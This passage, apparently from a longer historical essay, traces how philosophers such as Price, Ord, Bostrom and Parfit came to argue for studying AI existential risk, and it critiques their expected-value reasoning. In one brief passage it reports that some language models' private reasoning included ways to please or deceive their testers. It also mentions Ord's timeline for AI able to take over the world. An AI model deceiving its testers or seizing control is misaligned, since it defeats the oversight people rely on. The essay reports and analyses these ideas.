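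Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the first successful grants had leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, partly because of the centre's leadership and "initial reputational resources". He wanted to hire more scientists and engineers. The grants would run out in September 2018, and most of them did not pay for administrators, whom the centre badly needed.

Price described his role as "academic engineering". He did not consider himself a specialist in AI or in any of the centre's other scientific fields, and he saw his job as creating the communities of researchers who would tackle the problems. This made him a different sort of advocate from Bostrom and Chalmers, who had both added to the theory of superintelligence. Price's essays mostly restated other people's arguments clearly, and he put more of his effort into the centre.

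### The Leverhulme Centre

The largest sum came in December 2015, when the Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price was its director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who worked on machine learning, was his deputy. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) listed branches led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and expected about ten new research posts.

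The proposal for the Leverhulme Centre came out of CSER and the humanities institute that housed it, although the new centre was to be independent, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). While CSER studied catastrophic risks from many technologies, the new centre studied only AI, but it covered the benefits as well as the dangers, and near-term problems such as autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence. Price explained the change with the example of a self-driving car, which should take its passengers safely to their destination. People want AI to be safe too, he said, but they have hardly begun to discuss where it should take them.

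Four years after the taxi ride, Price was running a centre with secure funding for ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the length of the grant was among its most important features, because it would let talented people expect a lasting career in the field. The trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", so the subject's speculative character, which put off ordinary funders, may have helped this time.

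Cambridge later submitted CSER's record to the national assessment that helps decide how much research money British universities receive. The submission, *Existential Risk*, credits the centre with more than 35 expert workshops and with the creation of a parliamentary group for future generations, whose coordinator agreed that the group would not exist without CSER's research. It also says that a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which CSER wrote with Bostrom's institute and others, encouraged OpenAI to delay publishing some of its results in 2019. Universities write these submissions to win credit, and the claim about OpenAI is hard to check because the company could have had other reasons. CSER's role in the parliamentary group is clearer, since its researchers set the group up with members of both houses and ran its secretariat for the first year.

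Price remained academic director of the Leverhulme Centre until 2021 and is now an emeritus professor at both Cambridge and Bonn. In November 2023 his two centres, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre, became part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023). The institute's *People* page lists Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, as CSER's director and Rachel Adams as the Leverhulme Centre's executive director. CSER now has a master's degree in global risk and resilience, and in 2026 the University of Cambridge was looking for an assistant professor to help teach it.

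## Toby Ord and other moral philosophers: from global poverty to human extinction

Toby Ord became known for giving money away. He trained as a computer scientist before he turned to philosophy, and Ough writes that an argument by Peter Singer changed Ord's life. Singer argued that if you would ruin your coat to save a child drowning in a pond, you should be just as willing to spend the price of the coat on saving a child far away. Ord looked for the charities that did the most good for the money, found that they mostly fought neglected diseases in poor countries, and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance.

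In 2009 Ord met Will Crouch, now William MacAskill, a graduate student with similar ideas, and founded Giving What We Can with his help that year. Its members give at least a tenth of their income to charities they consider effective. They had pledged more than $2 billion by the time The New York Review of Books reviewed Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord also advised the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the British government on health and poverty.

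He was one of the first researchers Bostrom chose for FHI, and he was writing about global catastrophes there in 2008, a year before he started the charity. He didn't leave his work on poverty to study extinction, but his views on extinction had changed. When he was younger, he sometimes took comfort in thinking that the end of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. At Oxford he studied under Derek Parfit, whom he calls his mentor and who had argued nearly the opposite.

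Ord's worry about AI came partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he recalled finding Yudkowsky's account of the danger compelling about 15 years earlier. Yudkowsky imagined a program that was good only at improving its own code. It might make a thousand improvements in a day, so its makers would have to get its values right before they started it. Ord noticed how much of the danger came from self-improvement and wondered whether there should be a moratorium on it, but it was hard to campaign against something that nobody could do yet.

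Between 2008 and 2015, Ord wrote far less about AI than Bostrom did. His main contribution then concerned how to reason about disasters that have never happened.

### How much is a safety argument worth?

In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the new particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had written reports explaining why it would not. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg asked how much to trust such reports. The paper appeared in a journal in 2010.

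Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A). Ord and his colleagues suggested, as an example, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The sum is then

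(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The chance of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report. The report's own figure now has almost no effect on this estimate, which would still be one in a million if the physicists recalculated and got one in a trillion.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a scientific paper has a serious flaw. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical model's estimate, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make mistakes in 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses.

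Ord and colleagues distinguished mistakes in the calculations, in the model and in the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory could not include the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

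Before an earlier collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists put the risk that it would turn the planet into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3 per cent. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if it had not survived, nobody would be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

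This example shows that experts overlook things, but also that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion. That is awkward for the paper, because the size of the correction depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and nobody knows how to estimate that. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example would be two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. The authors admitted that this was the hardest number to estimate, but argued that anyone who assumes a very low value has to give a reason. For the new collider, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without an argument.

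They also dealt with several objections:

- *Uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it.* That is true of most estimates. But when an estimate is already next to zero, almost any other value is higher.
- *No argument is ever certain, so no risk could ever be acceptable.* A second argument that does not depend on the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. The best report on the new collider had three such layers: black holes should evaporate, they would probably be harmless if they didn't, and if both claims were false, dense stars that have plainly survived would have been destroyed long ago.
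- *By this reasoning, nobody should dare to drop a pencil.* Nobody can describe how a falling pencil would end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.
- *The paper might be wrong too.* Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is. The one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

The formula applies to AI, although the paper's case study was physics. Suppose a researcher argues that superintelligent machines are impossible this century, and you are 95 per cent sure the argument is sound. If you think there would be a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe should the argument fail, your overall estimate is one in a thousand, even though the argument itself implies no risk. This is a good reason not to treat a risk as zero because an expert calls it impossible. But the 2 per cent is an input to the formula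 and has to be estimated some other way.

### Killing 99 per cent and killing everyone

Whether a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million deserves attention depends on the stakes. Ord and his colleagues wrote that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves more study, while the same chance of a house fire does not. They counted only people already alive in their calculations, but added that losing all future generations might be even worse than those deaths.

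Parfit had made that point at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the second only 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because survivors of the first could eventually rebuild, and civilisation might then last for millions of years.

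The comparison assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would recover. If they didn't, the two wars would end in much the same way, which is why Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The argument also assumes that it is bad if people who might have lived never do. Many philosophers deny this, because nobody exists for whom it is bad. In Parfit's famous reply, a community uses up its resources, so people live much worse lives for centuries. The decision also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have been born. None of them is worse off than they would have been, yet the decision still seems wrong. An outcome can therefore, it seems, be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

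In Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard, a philosopher at the Cambridge centre, says that Parfit returned to the problem in the last year of his life and came to think he had rejected the opposing view too quickly. Parfit suggested that existing is perhaps not *better* for a person than never existing, but that a good life is still *good* for the person who has it. He sent off this solution less than eight hours before he died. Beard thinks it is brilliant, but says the vast majority of people think it makes no sense.

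Someone who isn't persuaded has other reasons to fear extinction. Hear This Idea mentions the billions of living people who would die, the loss of art and science, the debt people owe to the ancestors whose work they would be throwing away, and the possibility that no other intelligent life exists.

### Counting future lives

Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, would be worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives.

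Bostrom's second calculation allows for people who settle other star systems and run minds on computers. He put the potential at 10<sup>52</sup> or more lives of ordinary length. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that this is right, he wrote, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. The multiplication is wrong. One per cent of 10<sup>52</sup> is 10<sup>50</sup>, and the reduction in risk is 10<sup>-20</sup>, so the product is 10<sup>30</sup> lives, whereas a hundred billion times a billion is only 10<sup>20</sup>. He understated his result by a factor of ten billion, and it made no difference to his argument. This is a reason to be uneasy about numbers this large, because an error that would ruin most calculations can pass unnoticed.

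Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student at Rutgers University, defended the reasoning in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that what matters most, from a global perspective, is the general path along which humanity develops over the coming millions, billions or trillions of years. People can influence that path by preventing extinction or by making a surviving civilisation better.

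Beckstead's estimate of how long the future might be uses smaller numbers than Bostrom's and is easier to check. According to Hear This Idea, he assumes at least a 1 per cent chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance that it survives for 100 trillion, presumably by settling space. Multiplying 1 per cent by 1 per cent by 100 trillion gives an expected future of 10 billion years. If both guesses are ten times too high, the result is still 100 million years. But nearly all of the expected value comes from the one-in-10,000 chance that humanity survives for 100 trillion years.

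Singer's drowning child argument had led Ord to send his money to poor countries, but the reasoning in Beckstead's dissertation can lead to a very different conclusion. Beckstead thought that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and produce more, which affects the future.

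### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters and found people talking mostly about AI. When he doubted whether donations could do anything about it, attendees told him that even a minute chance of success outweighed global poverty, given 10<sup>52</sup> future people. Matthews objected in the online magazine Vox that this logic could justify almost anything, including paying a wizard who asked for ten dollars to cast a spell that would save humanity. He added that nobody could tell whether a donation reduced the risk by one part in 10<sup>17</sup> or by far less.

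Bostrom described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). In the paper, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward the next day in return for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet.

Advocates have two replies. The first is that the mugger's conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid, as Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Their argument uses a series of gambles that starts with a sure thing. Each later gamble has a slightly smaller chance of winning but a vastly bigger prize. If each gamble is better than the one before it, then the last, with almost no chance of winning, is better than the sure thing. To avoid this conclusion, you have to say that at some step a tiny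 loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Both are strange, so the objection does not refute the stakes argument, though a reader may reasonably prefer one of them to the mugger's conclusion.

The other, simpler reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. If the chance that AI will cause extinction is something like one in ten, and a research programme could reduce that by one percentage point, the expected saving is 80 million of the people now alive, without counting future generations. With Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, the expected saving is 80 living people, and the case depends entirely on people not yet born.

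"Probing the Improbable" (2008) argued that an estimate of one in a billion is usually less certain than it looks. The same must be true of an estimate that a donation reduces the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. An error in the collider estimate was likely to mean that the risk was higher, but an error in the donation estimate might equally mean that the money does nothing or makes matters worse, for instance by drawing more people into building dangerous machines. Advocates therefore do much better to rely on probabilities large enough to debate.

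### What if the danger never passes?

David Thorstad, who also doubted the intelligence explosion, disputed these sums in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). He objected that Bostrom treats a reduction in risk over a billion years as small. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the average risk would have to be below two in a million per century for ten million centuries. A "mere" millionth of a percentage point therefore requires near-perfect safety throughout. Thorstad added that Bostrom neglects the other dangers humanity will face after it survives this one, and assumes that the population will stay near the most the Earth can support.

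A calculation in *The New York Review of Books* shows how much the risks in later centuries matter. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stays at that level, humanity can expect to last six centuries, counting this one. Halving the risk for this century only would raise the expectation to six and a half centuries, and removing it would raise it to seven. Thorstad had proved in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if the risk is constant and every century is equally valuable, making this century perfectly safe is worth exactly one extra century of human life, whatever the level of risk, so the benefit is large but not astronomical.

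So pessimism about the future weakens the stakes argument, because someone who thinks humanity will always face a high risk of extinction has little reason to expect it to survive for a billion years.

Ord answers that the danger could pass. He hopes for "existential security", a state of the world in which the risk is low and stays low. Suppose humanity reached it after this century and faced only natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, which on Ord's figures threaten extinction in at most one century in 10,000. Halving this century's risk would then add about 833 centuries instead of half of one. The arithmetic is correct. The two sides disagree about whether people who have made the world so dangerous will make it safe within a few generations and keep it safe, and Ord needs a reason to believe they will. He proposes norms, treaties and institutions, and expects them to take decades.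 He may be right, but this is a hope about politics, and the number of stars is not evidence for it.

The reviewer had the opposite complaint, that the argument demands too much. If people could permanently halve the risk, from one in six to one in twelve, humanity's expected future would grow from six centuries to twelve. Halving it again would add twelve more, and a third halving would add 24. Each sacrifice makes the next one more worthwhile, and the living could become "moral slaves" to people who might exist in millions of years. In practice, Ord asks for very little. The world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing its own technological destruction as on ice cream, and he suggests raising this to the same amount. The reviewer thought that entirely reasonable but objected to the principle because it gives no reason to stop there.

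### Singer, Parfit and the effective altruists

The subject gained the support of Singer, who could not easily be accused of forgetting the poor. In August 2013 he published a short essay, *Preventing Human Extinction*, with Beckstead and Matt Wage, a former student of Singer's who later gave money to the Cambridge centre. The essay begins with asteroids, putting the chance that one will wipe out humanity this century at about one in a million, and then discusses engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and dangerous future technologies. It argues that a small risk of extinction is no excuse for complacency, just as nobody would ignore a one in a thousand chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor.

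Singer returned to extinction in the last chapter of *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), a book about effective altruism, and listed superintelligent AI among the possible causes. This was a modest endorsement, since most of the book is about other ways of helping people and animals. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), a newspaper column, he warned that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern can shrink present problems to almost nothing and justify almost anything done in the name of survival.

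Parfit published nothing on AI, but in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that people live during "the hinge of history" and that what matters most is to avoid ending human history. Ough writes that Parfit "was said to have" received *Superintelligence* as a "work of importance". This is hearsay, though it would not be surprising, since Parfit had cared about extinction for thirty years and the book's author had been his lodger.

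Parfit's influence through other people is much better documented. Beard calls these people "Parfit's children", and the group includes Ord, MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and Beard. In Beard's view, Parfit was not very practical and trusted others to use his arguments.

Several of these philosophers took up AI risk through effective altruism. In 2014 Ord, MacAskill, Beckstead, Bostrom and three others wrote *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a short brief for policymakers. It discussed AI alongside synthetic biology, geoengineering and new ways of manufacturing weapons. It stressed the political danger that rapid progress in AI might give a single country a decisive advantage over the rest. This jointly written brief contains the clearest warning about AI in MacAskill's work up to 2015.

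The link between charity and AI risk was partly personal, since Ord worked at FHI while he was starting Giving What We Can. It also came from the method of comparing charities by how much good each pound does. Anyone who does this will eventually ask whether some cause is a thousand times better than malaria nets, and under the stakes argument, AI risk is a candidate. The movement later gave the ideas that came out of FHI "considerable financial muscle", in Ough's phrase. Thorstad and Matthews dispute whether it should have. The answer depends much more on how likely a catastrophe is, and on what money can do about it, than on how many people might live in other galaxies.

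### One in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. AI accounts for more than half of his total of 1 in 6.

Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that AI had about an even chance of being able to outdo people at almost every task within the century. His estimate of a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. He called the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", but thought that a reader who put the risk at 1 in 100 should still treat it as a global priority. His estimates are guesses, unsupported by data like the records of asteroid impacts,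 and he meant them to show only the rough size of each risk.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the figures had moved very far. He saw changes in both directions for AI. The game-playing systems he had in mind when he wrote the book were built to win and had no information about human values. Language models had been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people approve and disapprove of, so the difficulty had shifted from telling machines about ethics to "making them care". They were also not inherently agents. However, the largest companies in the world were now racing one another, though governments had finally begun to pay attention.

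One of these comforts no longer held by 2025, when Ord explained in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that companies had begun to train language models by trial and error on programming and mathematics, which made the models behave more like agents again. Some models' private reasoning included ways to please or deceive their testers. He said the case for AI risk was "certainly less speculative now", but that people should still respect the able researchers who thought it overblown.

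By July 2026 Ord was openly calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, whereas some 15 years earlier he had thought of banning AI self-improvement. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him, he prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by itself, while society would have to decide to lift a moratorium. He thinks that China and the United States could agree on one once the danger becomes visible, and that people give up too quickly on finding ways to check for cheating. During the Cold War, the two superpowers sawed bombers in half on the runway so that the other side's spy planes could see they were being scrapped.

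Ord now considers an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible. Even a brief burst of self-improvement worries him, because the machines' abilities might grow faster than people's ability to control them, and a system with the wrong goals could pass those goals on to its successors. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, though he told Wiblin he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

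## What their reasons had in common and where they differed

The four main advocates came to AI risk from different subjects and by different routes, but between 2008 and 2015 they made much the same recommendation, that more people should study it.

| | Earlier speciality | What prompted the move | Main reason given | Stated confidence | Chief outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Probability and the Doomsday Argument | Transhumanist mailing list, 1996 | Value of the long future | Called 10–20% typical of estimates for all existential risks this century | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
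| Chalmers | Consciousness | Invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit | Practical importance and philosophical interest | Over one-half for human-level AI before 2100 | Journal paper (2010) |
| Price | Philosophy of time | Taxi ride with Jaan Tallinn, 2011 | No grounds for confidence that people would come through | 0–10% for catastrophe from AI this century | Newspaper essay (2013) and the Cambridge centre |
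| Ord | Ethics and global poverty | Parfit's teaching, Yudkowsky's warnings and a post at FHI | Value of the long future | 1 in 10 for catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years | *The Precipice* (2020) |

Singer and Parfit wrote too little about AI to compare with them.

The figures measure different things. Chalmers estimated the probability that advanced AI would be built, not that it would cause a disaster. Bostrom reported other people's estimates of all existential risks combined, and added that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. Only Price and Ord estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI, and both did so after 2015. While the advocates were still trying to win an audience, they needed an argument that didn't depend on such an estimate.

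### A vast loss and the burden of proof

All four argued in some form that people who want to ignore a vast possible loss have to show that it is improbable enough to ignore. Chalmers thought that even a small chance of a singularity justified thinking about it. Ord and his colleagues warned that a reassuring calculation is only as good as the argument behind it, and Price put the burden of proof on the optimists. Bostrom had already supplied a premise for this argument in 2002. He wrote that if people don't know whether something is objectively risky, "then it is risky in the subjective sense", and that they have to act on the subjective risk.

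Someone can accept this reasoning and still think a singularity is unlikely. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper for teachers of the subject, rates the singularity as less probable than the other problems it covers but calls the stakes "extremely high".

Price gave the fullest statement of the argument in "Big Bang, Low Bar", which he wrote after a 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He thought this principle lacked a slogan. Every scientist knows that correlation is not causation, so anyone who confuses the two can expect to be corrected. Price wanted a phrase that would make it as easy to correct people who dismiss a disaster because it seems unlikely.

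People who deal with ordinary dangers already set a higher standard of proof for the conclusion that would do more harm if it were wrong. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it would be too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked sarcastically whether he should wait until April, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's management was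 aiming for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

The comparison with Boisjoly is too generous to the people who worry about AI, as Price partly admits. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed and had data on it, whereas nobody had yet designed the machine that worried Price.

Price uses commercial aviation to estimate how much risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in every 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a "very crude upper bound". With 8 billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. That is close to the 1,000 expected deaths that Ord and his colleagues supposed society would accept from a particle collider, although Price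 used a different method.

The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and Price doesn't explain what counts as a flight in AI. If the whole technology counts as one flight, the limit is one in 10 million. If each new system counts as a flight, a thousand systems could bring the total risk to about one in 10,000.

Either way, hardly any sceptic could meet the standard. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that superintelligence is impossible, and who sees a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is possible, still accepts a risk of one in a million, which is ten times too high. Price concludes that *Nature* cannot have had the expertise to be as certain as the standard requires. He is right, but it is hard to think of any frightening claim that an editorial could dismiss under this rule.

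### Asteroids and demons

Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, had seen the difficulty in late 2012, when newspapers were illustrating the news about the Cambridge centre with red-eyed robots. In a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he described a large asteroid that might hit the Earth, with experts disagreeing widely about the odds. He thought most people would happily pay astronomers to find out, because they could then either relax or start on a defence. He then imagined somebody proposing research into the danger of summoning demons, and expected his readers to shake their heads at the idea.

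This is a hard test for Price's principle because demons could presumably do as much damage as an asteroid, so the size of the loss can't justify ignoring them. People don't ignore them because of a calculation either. A commenter under the post suggests disregarding any risk below one in 7 billion a year, since it would cause less than one expected death annually even if it killed everybody. But the commenter adds that to be sure a risk is that small, you need three or four independent arguments, each 99.9 per cent certain. Few people have three independent arguments against demons, and nobody thinks less of them for ignoring demons without such arguments.

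Some filter is necessary, because anyone who weighs threats by size alone will give in to whoever makes the biggest one. Superintelligent machines might have the same weakness. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that hands over resources to a stranger who threatens to eradicate paperclips throughout an infinite universe, even if the chance that the threat is real is only one in a trillion.

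Sandberg proposed that the effort people put into checking an idea should depend on how likely it seems beforehand, how much it would matter, and how much later work the check could save. This is sensible advice for dividing up a research budget, but it doesn't distinguish AI from demons, because it starts from a judgement of how likely each is, and Sandberg thought that many people put the two in the same category.

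A better answer is that some frightening stories are offset by opposite ones that seem just as likely. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats an old objection to Pascal's argument for believing in God. Many religions promise bliss to their own believers and torment to everyone else, and for all anybody knows, some god punishes belief. The same objection applies to demons. Without evidence about what they want, a ritual seems as likely to protect the world as to end it, so the danger gives you no reason to do one thing rather than another. With AI, there are specific reasons to expect some outcomes more than others, such as Bostrom's claim that more resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal.

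The cancelling is still a matter of degree. AI might cure diseases or prevent some other catastrophe, and Bostrom counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe in itself, so a permanent ban on AI also risks a vast loss. Research into the dangers costs little by comparison and is useful whatever it finds. The principle therefore supports the research the philosophers were asking for in 2013 much more strongly than it supports stopping the technology.

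Price's filter is instead to listen to experts. He grants that if tiny probabilities matter, his principle could forbid almost anything, and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. He also thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He puts the risk over the next hundred years near Ord's 10 per cent and insists that he is not making an argument like Pascal's.

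This answer was much stronger in 2023 than it would have been ten years earlier. By 2023 many leading AI researchers were worried, and that March a number of them signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Asilomar panel of 2009 was mostly sceptical, so anyone who had followed Price's advice then and asked the experts would have been reassured. His evidence for the larger probabilities is a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is not a neutral source.

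Other people doubt that such numbers mean much. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that people make speculation look rigorous by attaching figures to it. They accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophe from AI, and recommends ways of handling uncertainty that go beyond asking experts for probabilities. Price's answer to this kind of objection was that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people have to use rough estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. That is true, but the same argument applies equally to the risk of an alien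 invasion.

AI differs most clearly from demons in having a mechanism that critics can inspect. Asteroids have hit the Earth before. For AI, brains show that matter can be intelligent, engineers keep improving their machines, and Eurisko won its naval war games by methods that appalled the other players. None of this proves that superintelligence will arrive or do harm, but a critic can examine each step and say where it fails, which nobody can do with the steps from a ritual to the end of the world. So the person who raises the alarm also has a burden, which is to describe how the disaster would happen before the sceptic has to reply. Chalmers and Bostrom provided most of that description for AI, and without it Price's principle would give little support to concern about AI risk.

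A filter of this kind will sometimes reject real dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers a critic, Fearon, who asked how anyone can define something people cannot yet conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. A medieval doctor who blamed smallpox on invisible particles would have sounded much like a demonologist. But the example shows only that a threat nobody understands can be real, which doesn't help anyone pick out the true stories in advance.

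### What each of them cared about

The philosophers' other reasons differed. If superintelligent machines had been proven harmless, Price would have had little left to worry about, but Chalmers would still have wanted to write his paper. He had been fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point, and was a little disappointed when it dropped out of later discussions.

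He also believed that the singularity turned old puzzles about minds, values and personal identity into matters of life and death. A conference report by the Future of Life Institute (2016) quotes Susan Schneider, a contributor to his symposium, as saying that with AI "philosophy is a matter of life and death". Müller (2016), in *New developments in the philosophy of AI*, expected the long-term risks to make classical questions about computation and rationality urgent again. A reader may want to discount these views a little, since philosophers probably like the idea that the fate of the world depends on their field.

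Price's reason requires the fewest beliefs. It doesn't depend on a date for the arrival of superintelligence or a theory about future generations. When he compares *Challenger* with AI, he sets seven deaths against the 8 billion people now alive and mentions the future of the biosphere only in passing. You can agree with him even if you think nothing is lost when possible people never exist. But nobody can work out how much to spend, or on what, just from a lack of grounds for confidence.

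Bostrom and Ord cared most about the long future. In 2013 Bostrom proposed a rule called maxipok, which tells people to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This reasoning can justify far more effort than Price's can, but only if the future is likely to be long and future lives count. It also led Bostrom to write that "perhaps the strongest reason" for judging the total risk significant was the extreme size of the values at stake. This is odd, because the size of a loss is a good reason to care about a risk but not evidence that the loss is likely.

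Bostrom and Ord's appeal to the number of future lives has an unsolved problem. One of the first questions Bostrom asked Ord at Oxford was how anyone's actions could change the balance of happiness and suffering in a universe with infinitely many beings. If the total is already infinite, adding 10<sup>52</sup> lives seems to leave it unchanged. They discussed this at length but made no progress. "My main thinking is that we can sort it out later," Ord told Khatchadourian. Price doesn't need to solve the problem, because his reason never depended on such a total.

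The four philosophers gave different reasons, but they had not reached their views independently, so their views do not count as four separate pieces of evidence. Bostrom belonged to the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, and Chalmers read Yudkowsky's website in 1997. Ord found Yudkowsky's warnings compelling and worked for Bostrom. Price drew on Tallinn's account and referred his own readers to Chalmers.

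### Philosophers without expertise in AI

Many AI researchers objected more simply that the people giving these warnings didn't know enough about AI. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, noted in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the warnings came mostly from outside the core of his field. He had watched Bostrom speak at a conference in Phoenix that year. Oren Etzioni got supportive laughs there for pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea. More bluntly, one leading researcher compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft told Khatchadourian that the subject was really religion.

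The objection doesn't apply equally to all four. Bostrom, Chalmers and Ord had studied AI or computer science, though none of them built AI systems for a living. Price acknowledged that he had no such background.

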